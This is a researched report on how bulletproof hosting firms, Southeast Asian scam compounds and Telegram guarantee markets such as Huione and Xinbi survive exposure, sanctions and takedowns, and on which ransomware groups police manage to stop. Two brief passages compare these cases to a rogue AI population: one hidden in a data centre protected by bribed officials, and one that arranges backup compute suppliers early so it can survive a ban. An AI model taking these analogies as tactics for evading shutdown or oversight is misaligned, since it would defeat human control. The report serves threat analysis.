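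The infected computers that sent the spam were still in homes and offices all over the world, but they had lost contact with the servers that controlled them. A few days later, McColo got back online for some hours through another carrier, TeliaSonera, and botnet operators used the time to direct infected machines to servers elsewhere. By the second half of March 2009, a little over four months after the disconnection, Google's email filtering service was measuring about as much spam as before.

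McColo was easy to cut off because so much depended on one company with two main carriers. Arnold says most bulletproof hosts now split their operations among several companies and suppliers, partly to make takedowns harder. Stark Industries is the best-documented example.

### Stark Industries

The Moldovan brothers Iurie and Ivan Neculiti founded Stark Industries Solutions and registered it in Britain on 10 February 2022, two weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. Stark mostly sold the servers of the brothers' main company, PQ.Hosting, and Ivan Neculiti described it as a "white label" brand that resellers could use. Pro-Russian hacktivists soon used those servers for denial-of-service attacks on European targets, and the criminal group FIN7 used them when it resurfaced in early 2024.

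Outsiders knew most of this long before any government acted. In May 2024 the security news site KrebsOnSecurity published a profile of Stark that named the brothers and the two companies that connected Stark to the internet, PQ.Hosting and a Dutch firm called MIRhosting. The EU imposed sanctions a year later.

By then Stark had already begun moving. UFO Hosting registered in Russia in February 2025, and around 10 April Stark started transferring its Russian IP addresses to the new company. By mid-May UFO Hosting was announcing 21 blocks of 256 addresses each, most of which had come from Stark. Recorded Future suspects that the owners already expected sanctions in April. The evidence that they expected them that early is mainly the timing of the transfers, but the next moves are hard to explain unless they did.

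On 8 May the Moldovan service of Radio Free Europe reported, citing a leaked EU document, that the Neculiti brothers were on the next sanctions list. Five days later a new company, PQ Hosting Plus, appeared in the European address registry. By 16 May it had taken over Stark's network number.

The EU sanctioned Stark and the two brothers on 20 May. The official list did not include PQ.Hosting, although the text mentioned it several times and some news reports said it had been sanctioned too. On 29 May PQ.Hosting announced that it had ceased to exist and that everything it owned now belonged to THE.Hosting, under new management. The legal entity behind the new name was WorkTitans, a Dutch company that presented itself as a recruitment agency and had a broken vacancy page on its website. Stark's addresses began moving to WorkTitans the same day, and by 24 June WorkTitans had its own network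 number.

All this fooled few specialists. The registry's public records for PQ.Hosting, UFO Hosting and THE.Hosting shared one email address, which Recorded Future traced to a Russian network operator. That August, Recorded Future concluded that the sanctions had been "largely ineffective". KrebsOnSecurity found that Stark's business had moved to MIRhosting, and that WorkTitans' founder had also used a MIRhosting email address. The EU had not acted on that connection.

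Traffic data suggest the same. The security company GreyNoise saw malicious traffic move from Stark's old network to WorkTitans between August and November 2025. Some customers may have left, though. A reader who runs servers commented under the KrebsOnSecurity article that attacks from Stark's network had dropped and that most had moved to unrelated hosts. One anonymous comment isn't much evidence, and a move to other hosts would have done little to protect the people under attack.

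On 18 May 2026, a year after the sanctions, the Dutch financial crime agency FIOD arrested two men and seized more than 800 servers, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Netherlands Seizes 800 Servers, Arrests 2 for Aiding Cyberattacks* (2026). The article identifies the men as Andrey Nesterenko, who runs MIRhosting, and Youssef Zinad, the founder of WorkTitans. Help Net Security's *Authorities seize 800 servers used for cyberattacks and disinformation* (2026) reports that FIOD suspects WorkTitans was a front for the sanctioned parties and that the other company kept its servers online. THE.Hosting told customers that the data on their servers was lost.

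Nesterenko denies supporting cybercrime or evading sanctions. He says the hardware and customers had passed to WorkTitans before the sanctions appeared. The registry first recorded WorkTitans as an address holder on 28 May 2025, eight days after the sanctions. But addresses and hardware can change hands at different times, so the record doesn't show whether his account is true.

The arrests suggest that Recorded Future's verdict on the sanctions was too harsh in one respect. The sanctions didn't interrupt the service in 2025, but they made it a crime to supply the sanctioned parties, which is the offence FIOD is investigating. Stark's business had also moved to a company in the Netherlands, with servers in buildings that Dutch investigators could search.

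### Aeza

Russian authorities acted against Aeza's founders before American authorities did. On 1 April 2025 a Moscow court announced the arrests of several managers and employees, including the co-founders Arseny Penzev and Yuri Bozoyan. Prosecutors accused them of drug trafficking through BlackSprut, a darknet market that allegedly ran on Aeza's servers. Aeza said that BlackSprut had been a reseller's customer and that it had ended the contract. Russia's tolerance of criminals who attack foreigners did not extend to these two, who were accused of selling drugs to Russians.

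Aeza carried on without them. The United States sanctioned the company on 1 July 2025, accusing it of serving ransomware groups and operators of password-stealing software. Within 24 hours, Aeza had reportedly moved IP addresses to a company in Serbia. US officials say it also rebranded and built new infrastructure with no visible ties to the old business.

On 19 November the United States and Britain sanctioned Hypercore, which they described as a British front for Aeza. The Record's *US, allies sanction Russian bulletproof hosting services for ransomware support* reports that this second round of sanctions also covered Aeza's new director and two other front companies, one in Serbia and one in Uzbekistan. The authorities had taken 20 weeks to catch up. Qurium, a Swedish nonprofit that investigates online disinformation, told Vejnbender that hosts typically transfer their infrastructure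 to new companies within days of US sanctions.

Aeza was still operating in early December 2025. The EU had not sanctioned it, so it could keep running servers in Europe. Qurium named aurologic as one of the carriers that kept it connected.

### Media Land and "Yalishanda"

The November sanctions also covered Media Land, a St Petersburg company, and its director, Aleksandr Volosovik, known on criminal forums as Yalishanda. Krebs had linked the alias to Volosovik's name in 2019, about six years earlier. The National Crime Agency's *Prolific bulletproof hosting service sanctioned by the UK and allies* says he had been enabling online crime "for almost a decade", with customers including LockBit and Evil Corp.

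The United States, Britain and Australia this time jointly sanctioned two of Media Land's sister companies, ML.Cloud and Data Center Kirishi, avoiding the mistake the EU had made with PQ.Hosting. They also sanctioned Volosovik's financial manager and the man who allegedly collected customers' payments. But Media Land is in Russia and does not need to hide from the local police as a host in Amsterdam would. Western governments can mainly make it harder for Media Land to deal with foreign suppliers and banks.

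The NCA predicted on the day of the sanctions that they "will inhibit" the ability of Media Land's customers to plan and carry out crimes. No raid on Media Land comparable to the Dutch raid on WorkTitans is publicly known. Some Western investigations have gone further against other hosts, and The Record reports that several people have been sentenced to prison for running such services.

### The dispute over RIPE NCC

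Stark's IP address transfers all went through the database of RIPE NCC, a Dutch association that registers IP addresses and network numbers for Europe, the Middle East and parts of Central Asia. Recorded Future argues that a host with enough control over its registry entries can keep rebranding unless RIPE NCC intervenes. The broadcaster beIN has similarly complained that companies hosting pirated television register with false addresses and mailboxes nobody reads, so rights holders can't find anyone to send a takedown notice to.

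In *RIPE NCC Response on KYC challenges and beIN article*, Gabor de Wit, RIPE NCC's chief registry officer, replied that the complaint seemed to be based on a confusion between the registry and internet providers. The registry's database records who is responsible for a block of addresses, and the holders maintain part of that information themselves. It doesn't record who uses an address or what a website contains. Many networks get their addresses through a member organisation, and the registry then has a contract only with the member.

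Police run into the same limit. RIPE NCC's *Law Enforcement Authorities Requests 2025* reports that authorities asked the registry 81 times that year who was using particular IP addresses. The registry could only explain how to find the company responsible for each address block.

RIPE NCC has also defended its neutrality against governments. In 2022 it refused Ukraine's request to deregister the addresses of Russian networks, as EuRepoC's *Are Internet Sanctions a Good Idea?* recounts. Even before the war, most of the community around the registry wanted the EU to fully exempt internet numbers from sanctions, according to CENTR's *How to protect the neutrality of address stewards in Europe* (2021).

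A contributor to one of the registry's mailing lists also made a practical argument for keeping criminal hosts registered. In *Bulletproof servers causing mischief on the internet*, the contributor pointed out that most such addresses are on blocklists anyway and argued that the internet is better off if they stay properly registered. The Stark investigation supports this, since Recorded Future tracked the company through its name changes largely by using RIPE NCC's records.

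RIPE NCC must obey EU sanctions, but its freeze only stops a holder from getting more addresses or transferring the ones it has. The holder can keep using its addresses, and other networks can keep carrying its traffic, as CircleID's *RIPE NCC Freezes Internet Number Resources Under EU Sanctions* explains. In early September 2026, the registry froze the registrations of 28 Russian holders. Until then, it had confirmed and frozen only one Russian holder, according to *Das RIPE NCC friert erstmals Adressen vieler russischer Inhaber ein*, an article in the German newsletter Domain Brief. US sanctions do not bind the registry, which helps explain how Aeza could keep moving addresses after July 2025.

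A ban on transfers would still have mattered for Stark, because Stark used transfers to move its addresses away from the name on the sanctions list. But the ban takes effect only when the sanctions do, and by then Stark had already transferred its network number to a company that the EU did not list. RIPE NCC could have prevented that transfer only by questioning it in the few days after the press leak.

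The critics have a stronger case when they ask the registry to check who really controls a company that receives addresses than when they ask it to police what customers do. De Wit accepts that the registry must keep its own part of the records accurate, and checking who controls such a company is part of that. Even so, staff probably could not have lawfully refused a transfer between two companies when neither was yet under sanctions.

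### Seizures since late 2025

The Dutch raid on WorkTitans was one of several. In November 2025 Dutch police seized about 250 servers in The Hague and Zoetermeer from a hosting company, reportedly CrazyRDP, that had been active since 2022. The company had come up in more than 80 investigations, according to Security Boulevard's *U.S., International Partners Target Bulletproof Hosting Services* (2025).

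Silent Push had been watching Virtualine's network since February 2026, when machines began moving there from another known bulletproof host. In October, Dutch police took dozens of physical servers from a data centre in Limburg, which also knocked hundreds of virtual servers offline, Cybernews' *International crackdown takes bulletproof hosting provider offline* reports. Police also obtained data on more than 3,000 customers, which may prove more valuable than the hardware because they will still have those records even if the host replaces its servers.

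Within hours, Virtualine posted an open letter on a second domain, disputing the allegations and saying the company could rebrand and carry on, perhaps within a day. Silent Push found that parts of the network were still reachable but far fewer other networks were carrying its routes, which is usually a sign that an operator is in serious trouble.

Governments can also act against a carrier. On 27 November 2026 the US Commerce Department barred RETN, a large international carrier, from exchanging traffic with American networks starting 1 January 2027. WorkTitans' registry entry had listed RETN among the networks it would exchange traffic with, but the order cites only "undue and unacceptable risks" and doesn't mention criminal hosting. RETN says the decision is based on factual errors and plans to challenge it.

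In *What the RETN Order Exposes*, Remco van Mook, a former RIPE NCC board member, expects the order to be close to fatal for RETN worldwide. He also points out that RETN serves places with few other international carriers, including Ukraine, Armenia and Kazakhstan. Its customers had five weeks to find a replacement, and any network that relied on RETN alone could become unreachable from parts of the internet even though it had done nothing wrong.

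## How can large frauds run for years in plain sight?

The scam compounds of Southeast Asia are much easier for police to find than the building that houses a criminal host's servers. They consist of offices and dormitories behind high walls, some in former hotels, and researchers can map them from satellite images. UN News (2026), summarising a report by the UN Human Rights Office, reports that 74% of them are in the Mekong region, which includes Cambodia and Myanmar. At least 300,000 people work in such operations across Southeast Asia. Some sources estimate the industry's worldwide revenue at around $64 billion a year, though the UN cautions that its profits are hard to calculate.

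Outsiders have known about the scam compounds for years. UN Geneva's *Hundreds of thousands trafficked into online criminality in southeast Asia* gave earlier estimates that at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia might be held and forced to run scams. Hiding can't explain how these walled compounds stay open, although ransomware groups survive partly because nobody can find all their servers.

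### How the scams work

FinCEN's *Imposition of Special Measure Regarding Huione Group as a Foreign Financial Institution* (2025), a rule from the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, describes the best-known fraud, "pig butchering". The scammer befriends or romances a stranger online and, after winning their trust, recommends an investment in cryptocurrency. The victim sends money through a fake trading site that the scammers control. If the payments slow, the scammer may show the victim invented losses and urge them to send more money to cover them. If the victim tries to withdraw money, the scammer may say they must first pay taxes or exit fees. When the victim can't or won't pay any more, the scammer stops replying.

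The compounds need a lot of workers to keep up all these conversations. Many are trafficking victims. FinCEN says that traffickers abuse them, make them work up to 15 hours a day and sometimes resell them to other scam operations. In the Department of Justice's *Chairman of Prince Group Indicted for Operating Cambodian Forced Labor Scam Compounds*, US prosecutors allege that the compounds of Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate, had "phone farms" with thousands of phones and millions of mobile numbers, and that the chairman kept ledgers showing which fraud ran in which room.

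The UN's figure of 300,000 covers everyone working in the operations. Some of them may be there by choice, although some writers treat them all as captives.

### Local protection

A scam compound needs land, electricity, food deliveries, a way to bring workers across borders, and police who leave it alone. Survivors told the UN that border officials had helped recruiters and that police had threatened them and extorted money (United Nations, *UN report details grave abuses against those trafficked into scam centres*, 2026). US prosecutors allege that Prince Group's executives bribed public officials and used their political influence in several countries to avoid police action. No court has tested those allegations.

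Huione Group, a financial conglomerate in Phnom Penh, shows how openly the scammers' suppliers could work. Its payment company, Huione Pay, had eight branches in Cambodian cities. Cambodia's central bank has barred payment firms from dealing in cryptocurrency since 2018, yet Huione Pay traded it and was still registered with the bank in January 2025. Tom Robinson of Elliptic, which analyses cryptocurrency transactions, writes in RUSI's *Multi-Billion Dollar Guarantee Marketplaces Exploit Stablecoins for Scams* that the group had close links to Cambodia's ruling family. Those links don't prove that anyone protected the company, but the regulator had grounds to act long before it did.

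This protection is more active than the tolerance Russian ransomware groups mostly enjoy. If the survivors and prosecutors are right, some officials were taking money from the business or helping to run it. Foreign investigators who know a compound's address still need local police to get inside. They would have the same problem with a data centre running rogue AI agents if local officials profited from it.

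### Huione Guarantee

Robinson divides a scammer's needs into people to target, the means to reach and deceive them, and ways to move the money. From 2021 scammers could buy all of this on Huione Guarantee, a marketplace of Chinese-language chat groups on the messaging app Telegram. Its merchants sold stolen personal data, fake investment websites and money laundering services, and some also sold tasers and electrified shackles.

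Criminals who have never met have little reason to trust each other, and Huione Guarantee made its money by acting as the go-between. A merchant first paid a security deposit. TRM Labs' *How Telegram's Ban on Huione and Xinbi Has Reshaped the Guarantee Services* reports that sellers of malware or phishing kits typically deposited a few thousand dollars, while money launderers often had to deposit $20,000 to $70,000. According to TRM Labs' *Xinbi Marketplace Remains Active with USD 17.9 Billion in Total Volume*, the buyer, the seller and an administrator on such markets meet in a private chat room, and the administrator holds the buyer's payment in escrow until the seller delivers. If the buyer and seller disagree, the administrator decides who gets the money and can compensate the buyer from the merchant's deposit.

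Customers paid in USDT, a cryptocurrency that the company Tether issues and pegs to the dollar. USDT transactions are public, so analysts could track the marketplace's turnover even though they often couldn't tell who controlled a wallet.

In July 2024 Elliptic and other analysis firms published their findings about the marketplace Huione Guarantee. It replied on its website that "detention equipment" did not necessarily mean human trafficking. Huione Pay deleted every mention of the marketplace from its sites, and the group conceded that its customer checks were "seriously insufficient". The same month, a company that issues dollar-pegged cryptocurrency froze $29 million in a Huione wallet.

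Huione then tried to make itself harder to stop. In September it launched its own dollar-pegged currency, USDH, which it advertised as "unfreezable". In October it renamed Huione Guarantee to Haowang Guarantee, and in December it announced that it was buying a stake in a smaller marketplace, Tudou Guarantee. The July exposure doesn't seem to have driven customers away. Elliptic found that monthly inflows rose by 51% afterward, according to the news site ForkLog, though the scam industry was growing anyway, so the publicity may not have caused the rise.

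Public estimates of Huione Guarantee's size differ widely. Lawfare reports that by January 2025 Elliptic had counted more than 900,000 users and at least $24 billion in payments to its merchants since 2021. Chainalysis had put the total at $49 billion the year before, according to The Record's *Cambodian scam giant handled $49 billion in crypto transactions since 2021*. FinCEN identified far less, at least $4 billion in illicit proceeds that reached the whole Huione Group between August 2021 and January 2025, and its rule itemises less than a tenth of that. The larger figures measure turnover, not proven crime. Nearly $6 billion of Elliptic's total passed through a Telegram bot that people used mainly for gambling, though much of that may have been laundering too.

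### The ban of May 2025

On 1 May 2025 FinCEN named Huione Group a "primary money laundering concern" and proposed to cut it off from the US financial system. The measure became final in October and bars American banks from keeping correspondent accounts for the group. Foreign institutions use these accounts to make and receive dollar payments. Huione Pay's lawyers told FinCEN that the company was independent of the group and was fixing its compliance problems, but they offered no evidence that it was independent.

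A ban on bank accounts has little direct effect on people who send each other USDT. FinCEN cites an analysis by the firm Global Ledger, which found that Huione's wallets handled more than $10 billion in USDT between 1 May and 17 June.

Telegram's response mattered more. The company had removed Huione Guarantee's channels once before, but the administrators had backups ready and the marketplace carried on, though one central channel shrank from over 800,000 users to about 250,000. On 13 May Telegram also banned the usernames, according to ITC.ua's *Telegram closes two largest black online markets*, so the administrators could no longer use the old addresses to send customers to new channels. Huione Guarantee announced that it was closing and told its merchants to move to Tudou. Telegram also banned Xinbi Guarantee, the second-largest market of this kind.

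TRM Labs measured what happened to the money in the weeks after the ban, and again using data that ran to the winter.

| Service | Weeks after the ban | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Huione Guarantee | Daily inflows rose from $30 million to $40 million, then returned to $30 million | Down nearly 100% |
| Tudou Guarantee | Daily inflows up nearly 70-fold | Down about 74%; closed in early 2026 |
| Xinbi Guarantee | Daily inflows up almost 90% | Nearly double the pre-ban level by 22 December 2025 |
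| Huione Pay | Inflows up 50%, settling about 10% above the pre-ban level | Gone from Cambodia's business register by late July 2025; H-Pay took over its branches |

Tudou's 70-fold rise started from a very small base, so the total it went on to handle is a better measure of its size. Robinson puts that total at $14.6 billion, or about $60 million a day if nearly all of it came between the ban and the closure. TRM gives the same daily figure for Huione Guarantee, Tudou's parent, at its peak in 2024. Robinson and TRM may count differently, but Tudou appears to have taken over an amount of business close to its parent's peak.

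Merchants could move easily because they kept the same wallets. TRM found sellers from Huione Guarantee operating on Tudou with the same payment addresses. Tudou had no wallet service, so merchants kept their money at Huione Pay. Huione went on earning from customers it had supposedly given up, and the ban had by then mostly just changed the name of the marketplace they used.

### From Huione Pay to H-Pay

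Huione's payment business also changed its name. Cambodian authorities revoked Huione Pay's licence in March 2025, and by late July the company had disappeared from the country's business register. But another company, H-Pay, had incorporated in 2024 and obtained a payment licence by June 2025. FinCEN's *Definition of Huione Group, a Financial Institution Operating Outside the United States* (2026) reports that staff took down Huione Pay's signs soon after the US announcement in May, and that by November H-Pay's signs hung at the headquarters and several other branches. A journalist who called the old Huione Pay hotline was told that H-Pay's app would give access to the same services. H-Pay's early logo had the same red emblem and laurel wreaths as Huione Pay's, though the company later removed the wreaths.

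One of the old branches was inside a scam compound called "#8 Park". H-Pay replaced it too, and the compound's administrators required everyone inside to use H-Pay for payments.

In December 2025 so many customers tried to withdraw money from the renamed business, H-Pay, that it couldn't pay them all. A note on the headquarters door offered them a "Huione Deferred Payment Plan", although H-Pay was meant to have nothing to do with Huione. The central bank reportedly revoked H-Pay's licence as well in April 2026.

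US regulators were slower. FinCEN's final rule of October 2025 named Huione Pay but left out H-Pay, which had been licensed four months earlier. In June 2026 FinCEN proposed to add H-Pay and "any successor entity", meaning anyone who takes over Huione's assets or carries on its affairs under a new name. A similar rule might have helped the EU with Stark Industries, because the sanctions would also have covered the next company to run the business. Banks would still have to work out who the successors are. Lacking better data, FinCEN assumes in its cost estimate a 50% chance that it will have to notify banks of a new successor in any given year.

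### The Prince Group

The biggest blow to the industry so far was financial. Chen Zhi founded Prince Group in about 2015 and built it into a conglomerate of dozens of companies in more than 30 countries, with interests in property and finance. US prosecutors say it was also one of Asia's largest criminal organisations. They filed an indictment against Chen on 8 October 2025 and unsealed it six days later, according to The Hill's *US indicts ‘mastermind’ of Cambodian cyberscam network, seizes $15B in Bitcoin*.

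The indictment charges Chen with conspiracy to commit wire fraud and to launder money. Prosecutors say he ran the compounds personally and discussed beatings with his subordinates, once specifying that the victims should not be "beaten to death". They also say his associates hid the proceeds by splitting large sums of cryptocurrency across scores of addresses and then recombining them in fewer, which made the money hard to trace. Some of the stolen money paid for cryptocurrency mining, which Chen allegedly boasted was very profitable because it had no costs.

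On the day they unsealed the indictment, prosecutors asked a court to order the forfeiture of 127,271 bitcoin, then worth about $15 billion, in the largest forfeiture action in the Justice Department's history. Chen had kept the coins outside any exchange, in wallets whose private keys he held himself, so no company could have frozen them on request. The US government already had custody of the coins, but the department did not explain in its announcement how the government got them.

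The United States and Britain sanctioned Chen and his associates the same day. CyberScoop's *Officials crack down on Southeast Asia cybercrime networks, seize $15B* called the seizure and sanctions the most extensive action yet against cybercrime in the region. If the UN's revenue figure is roughly right, the seized coins were worth about a quarter of the industry's annual revenue. But the officials who spoke of "dismantling a criminal empire" did not list any compounds closed or workers freed, and Chen was at large.

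According to TRM, Chen was arrested in January 2026, the month Tudou announced its closure. Robinson attributes the closure to pressure from Chinese law enforcement. In April, Huione Group's chairman, Li Xiong, was extradited to China. Chinese authorities describe Li as a pivotal figure in Chen's enterprise and Huione as a Prince Group subsidiary. If they are right, the compounds and the payment company that served them belonged to the same organisation.

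Two governments with very different powers put pressure on these men. The United States could take the money and shut the group out of American banks. A marketplace that had survived the US measures closed after pressure from China, which also got hold of Huione's chairman. Most ransomware groups don't face comparable pressure, because the government with the most influence over them usually shelters them.

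None of this ended the scams. Later in 2026 Robinson found that Xinbi, whose business he describes as almost entirely enabling online scams, was handling $35 million a day, so people were still buying those services, whatever had happened to Prince Group's own compounds.

### Crackdowns on the compounds

Pressure has emptied compounds in some places. Laukkaing, the capital of the Kokang self-administered zone in northern Myanmar, near the Chinese border, was once so well known for scams that Huione Pay advertised a branch there. Knowing where the compounds were had not been enough to shut them. China campaigned against the border compounds from 2023, and FinCEN says a crackdown in 2023 and 2024 shut most of the scam operations in Laukkaing.

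Thailand tried another method in early 2025. Many compounds on Myanmar's side of the border relied on Thai supplies, so Thailand cut off power, fuel and internet service to the areas around them, as China Daily (2025) reported. In February the Thai army met a line of people who had apparently come out of the compounds and crossed the border. Thailand controlled the supplies, so it could cut them off without the consent of whoever was protecting the compounds. But a power cut also affects people in the district who have nothing to do with the scams.

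Both campaigns hurt the industry in particular places, but much of it moved. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) found in April 2025 that syndicates were shifting to remote and poorly policed parts of Laos, Myanmar and Cambodia. Investigators were also finding scam centres in Africa and Latin America, according to The Star's *UN researchers warn that Asian scam operations are spreading* (2025). Benedikt Hofmann, UNODC's acting regional representative, says in Scoop's *Cyberfraud in the Mekong reaches inflection point, UNODC reveals* that the syndicates were expanding partly as any growing business does and partly as a hedge in case the crackdowns got worse.

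A compound is harder to move than a block of internet addresses, which Stark and Aeza could transfer within days. Owners who move lose the building and may have to find new officials to bribe. But they can take workers and phones elsewhere, and the customers who buy stolen data or launder money through Telegram don't care which country a compound is in.

### Xinbi and the dependence on Telegram

Telegram's ban ended the Huione Guarantee name but helped its rival, Xinbi. In May 2025 Xinbi had about 233,000 users and had handled at least $8.4 billion since 2022. It promised to relaunch as "Xinbi 2.0" and was soon back on Telegram. Robinson says it created new channels, while TRM says it recovered its original identifiers, which Huione Guarantee could not do. When Robinson wrote in 2026, Xinbi had more than half a million users.

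Xinbi could grow because Telegram allowed it to operate. In May 2025, Telegram had said that it always removed scammers and money launderers when it found them. By the time Robinson's commentary went to press, Telegram's position was that it would no longer prohibit guarantee markets, because they gave Chinese users a way around their government's limits on moving money abroad. Some customers may have used Xinbi for that, but the policy also left open a market whose main customers, on Robinson's evidence, were scammers.

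Xinbi prepared for the possibility that Telegram would stop tolerating it. From June 2025 it encouraged users to move to SafeW, an encrypted messaging app from a Singapore company, and to a new wallet called XinbiPay. Few did so at first, but the move sped up in January 2026, after Chen's arrest and the announcement that Tudou would close. TRM Labs' *UK Becomes First Country to Sanction Xinbi* records that Britain imposed sanctions on 26 March. Xinbi stayed open. British sanctions had worked better the year before against BYEX, a cryptocurrency platform that scammers used for laundering, which shut down.

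The United States sanctioned Xinbi on 9 September 2026, along with the developers of SafeW and XinbiPay. US Treasury's *Treasury Cracks Down on Transnational Criminal Organization Behind Cyber Scam Operations* puts the market's total turnover at over $24 billion and says that criminals had moved there after the action against Huione. The Justice Department seized infrastructure and wallets. Telegram banned Xinbi the same day, according to TRM Labs' *The US Sanctions Xinbi, One of Southeast Asia's Largest Illicit Crypto Marketplaces* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine reported that the US Secret Service and Elliptic had announced that they had identified and frozen $52.8 million in cryptocurrency, and that Elliptic said the market appeared to be offline.

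The frozen money equalled only about a day and a half of Xinbi's turnover. Elliptic expects the uncertainty to do more damage than the loss, since a market that sells guarantees is little use if deposits can vanish. That is plausible, and H-Pay's customers behaved that way in December 2025. TRM adds that closing these markets helps investigators even if criminals go elsewhere, because a market's shared wallets mix everyone's money and hide who sent what to whom.

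These markets depended on Telegram more than a ransomware group depends on any single supplier. Telegram could remove hundreds of thousands of customers in a day, which no police force could do, but for more than a year it chose not to. A rogue AI population that rented all its processors from one cloud company would be just as dependent on that company's decisions, and might be equally safe until the company saw a reason to act. It would also have the same incentive to arrange a second supplier early. Xinbi had almost 16 months to do so between its two bans, and Robinson had warned before the second ban that dozens of near-identical markets were ready to replace it.

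## Why are some identified groups stopped and others not?

Evil Corp, LockBit, Stark Industries and Huione are well known partly because they kept operating after outsiders exposed them. Their survival shows that exposure can fail to stop a group, but not how often it fails. To calculate the failure rate, a researcher would have to list every group that investigators had identified by a certain date, including largely forgotten ones that police shut down within months.

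Even a complete list of the groups active today would overrepresent long-lived ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all new groups last three months and the other half last five years. The long-lived groups last 20 times as long, so on any given day about 20 of them will be active for every short-lived one. Someone who studied only the groups active that day would conclude that nearly all groups last for years, though only half do.

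Police publicity overrepresents groups that were stopped, because police hold press conferences about those groups and seldom about investigations that ran out of leads. A group that changes its name can also look like one that closed. Comparing stopped groups with surviving ones can therefore suggest why exposure fails to stop some groups, but it can't measure how much each cause matters.

### KillSec

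KillSec was a ransomware service that appeared around 2024. It was among the cheapest on the market, and its control panel let people with little technical skill run attacks, according to the security firm Halcyon, which Reddick (2026) cites in *Police disrupt KillSec ransomware, arrest suspected teenage leader*. The attackers got in through software flaws and badly secured cloud storage, copied sensitive files and threatened to publish them, sometimes without encrypting anything. *Police Target KillSec Ransomware Group with Arrests and Seizures* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that they also offered stolen data for sale at $5,000 to $500,000. The group used AI to build and run its infrastructure and to pick out potential victims, according to *Hunderte Angriffe*, a report by the German news agency dpa-AFX.

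In March 2025 KillSec listed a company in Puerto Rico on its leak site and gave it seven days to pay. The company didn't answer, and the group published about 180 gigabytes of data, according to ABC Color's *Puerto Rico anuncia captura en Reino Unido de neerlandés* (2026). El Nuevo Día's *Federales anuncian arresto de holandés por ataque cibernético a una empresa* (2026) reports that the leak included samples of patients' data.

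Police in several countries had begun investigating by then. The FBI's office in San Juan worked with the Guardia Civil to look for members who might live in Spain. Telecinco's *Detenido un hacker de 16 años en Alicante como líder de Killsec* (2026) reports that the Spanish investigators started with only a profile picture and identified an administrator in the province of Alicante. Catalan police were investigating an attack that had cost a local company nearly €1 million, and the two forces set up a joint team. The state police in Hamburg led the wider investigation, which covered at least 70 attacks in Germany.

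On 30 September 2026 police took control of the leak site and secured at least 110 terabytes of data. They searched eight properties in Greece, Romania, Spain and the United Kingdom and made three provisional arrests, according to The Brussels Times (2026). They had also taken control of five central servers during the investigation.

News reports then disagreed about who was in custody. Europol, the EU's police agency, described a 16-year-old as the suspected main operator but didn't make clear whether he was one of the three, judging by *Najstnik naj bi vodil izsiljevalsko skupino, povezano z okoli 1000 napadi*, a Slovenian article that closely follows its statement. Eurojust, the EU's agency for cooperation between prosecutors, announced the arrest of "teenagers" in the headline *Teenagers suspected of leading ransomware group arrested during international operation*. Heute's *16-Jähriger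 als Kopf von Hacker-Bande enttarnt* counted an 18-year-old among the three.

Spanish police confirmed that they had arrested the 16-year-old. Police arrested the other two, both in their twenties, one in Britain and one in Romania, according to a Europol spokesperson in a Reuters story carried by The Straits Times, *Spanish police arrest 16-year old leader of hacker group in Europe-wide probe* (2026). Investigators had also identified, but not arrested, a developer who turned 18 in August, which probably explains the mention of an 18-year-old.

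On 16 September, a US grand jury in Puerto Rico indicted the man arrested in Britain, a Dutch national named Fouad Eltibrizi, on hacking and extortion charges that carry up to ten years in prison. The United States is seeking his extradition. The accusations against all of these suspects are still untested in court.

Europol attributes about 1,000 suspected attacks to KillSec and counts about 500 of them as successful so far. The security company Group-IB, which helped the police, found only 274 victims that KillSec had claimed publicly. Some of the other victims may have paid before KillSec listed them, and Europol and Group-IB may also define an attack differently.

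Police closed KillSec's site within about two and a half years of its appearance, while LockBit ran for more than four before Operation Cronos. The clearest difference is that all three KillSec suspects lived in countries whose police took part in the investigation. KillSec also depended on a small core team that developed the ransomware and approved each copy of it, according to Group-IB. The company's chief executive, Dmitry Volkov, argues that criminals can replace servers in weeks but can't replace such people, and that catching them is "what turns a takedown from a pause into an end". Group-IB has an interest in presenting the operation as decisive, but Evil Corp's repeated comebacks under the same leaders support his argument. Whether KillSec has ended will depend partly on the suspects who are still free, and investigators are still looking for other members.

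### Lapsus$

Lapsus$ was a loose group of hackers, several of them British teenagers, who broke into companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and Uber in 2022 and boasted about it on Telegram. They were easy for police to reach. British police arrested Arion Kurtaj, a teenager from Oxford, in January 2022, and in March announced the arrests of seven people aged 16 to 21.

Kurtaj kept hacking while on bail. In September 2022, when he was living in a hotel and police had taken his laptop, he used a mobile phone, the hotel television and an Amazon streaming stick to break into Rockstar Games and steal clips of an unreleased Grand Theft Auto game. Doctors judged him unfit to stand trial. In 2023 a jury found that he had carried out the hacks, and a judge ordered him detained indefinitely in a secure hospital.

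The group's attacks largely stopped after the autumn of 2022, although in 2025 other hackers were using its name, calling themselves "Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters". The case suggests that a group is much easier to stop when its members live within reach of the police, but that an arrest can achieve little if the suspect soon gets back online.

### Safe havens and state protection

Suspects' location affects whether they are arrested more than their nationality does, although many accounts of ransomware treat Russian nationality as the obstacle. teiss' *8Base ransomware group leaders arrested in European law enforcement operation* reports the arrest of four leaders of the 8Base ransomware group and the takedown of 27 servers. All four were Russians who were in Thailand. In June 2026 police arrested two alleged administrators of AudiA6, a service that laundered cryptocurrency for ransomware gangs.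 One was Russian and the other Ukrainian, according to the FDIC OIG, a US government watchdog for the banking sector, and both were in Georgia.

French authorities brought the main suspect in the Ragnar Locker case before magistrates in Paris in October 2023. Eurojust linked that group to attacks on 168 companies since 2020. By contrast, the main suspects in the case of NoName057(16), a pro-Russian group that floods websites with traffic, were living in Russia when Eurojust's *Hacktivist group responsible for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure in Europe taken down* (2025) announced seven arrest warrants.

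| Suspects | Location | Result |
|---|---|---|
| KillSec: alleged administrator and two others | Spain, Britain and Romania | Arrests, September 2026 |
| 8Base: four alleged leaders | Thailand | Arrests, February 2025 |
| Ragnar Locker: main suspect | France | Brought before magistrates, October 2023 |
| AudiA6: two alleged administrators | Georgia | Arrests, June 2026 |
| NoName057(16): main suspects | Russia | Arrest warrants, July 2025 |

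The table contains only cases that police chose to announce, so it can't show what share of suspects police in Spain or Thailand catch. But the pattern fits what investigators report from larger operations. When police in several countries attacked a set of malware services in May 2024, they arrested four people and added eight more to Europol's most-wanted list (Corder 2024, Associated Press). The Brussels Times' *Major police operation against ransomware* reports that the new names on that list after a later round of the same campaign were mainly Russian.

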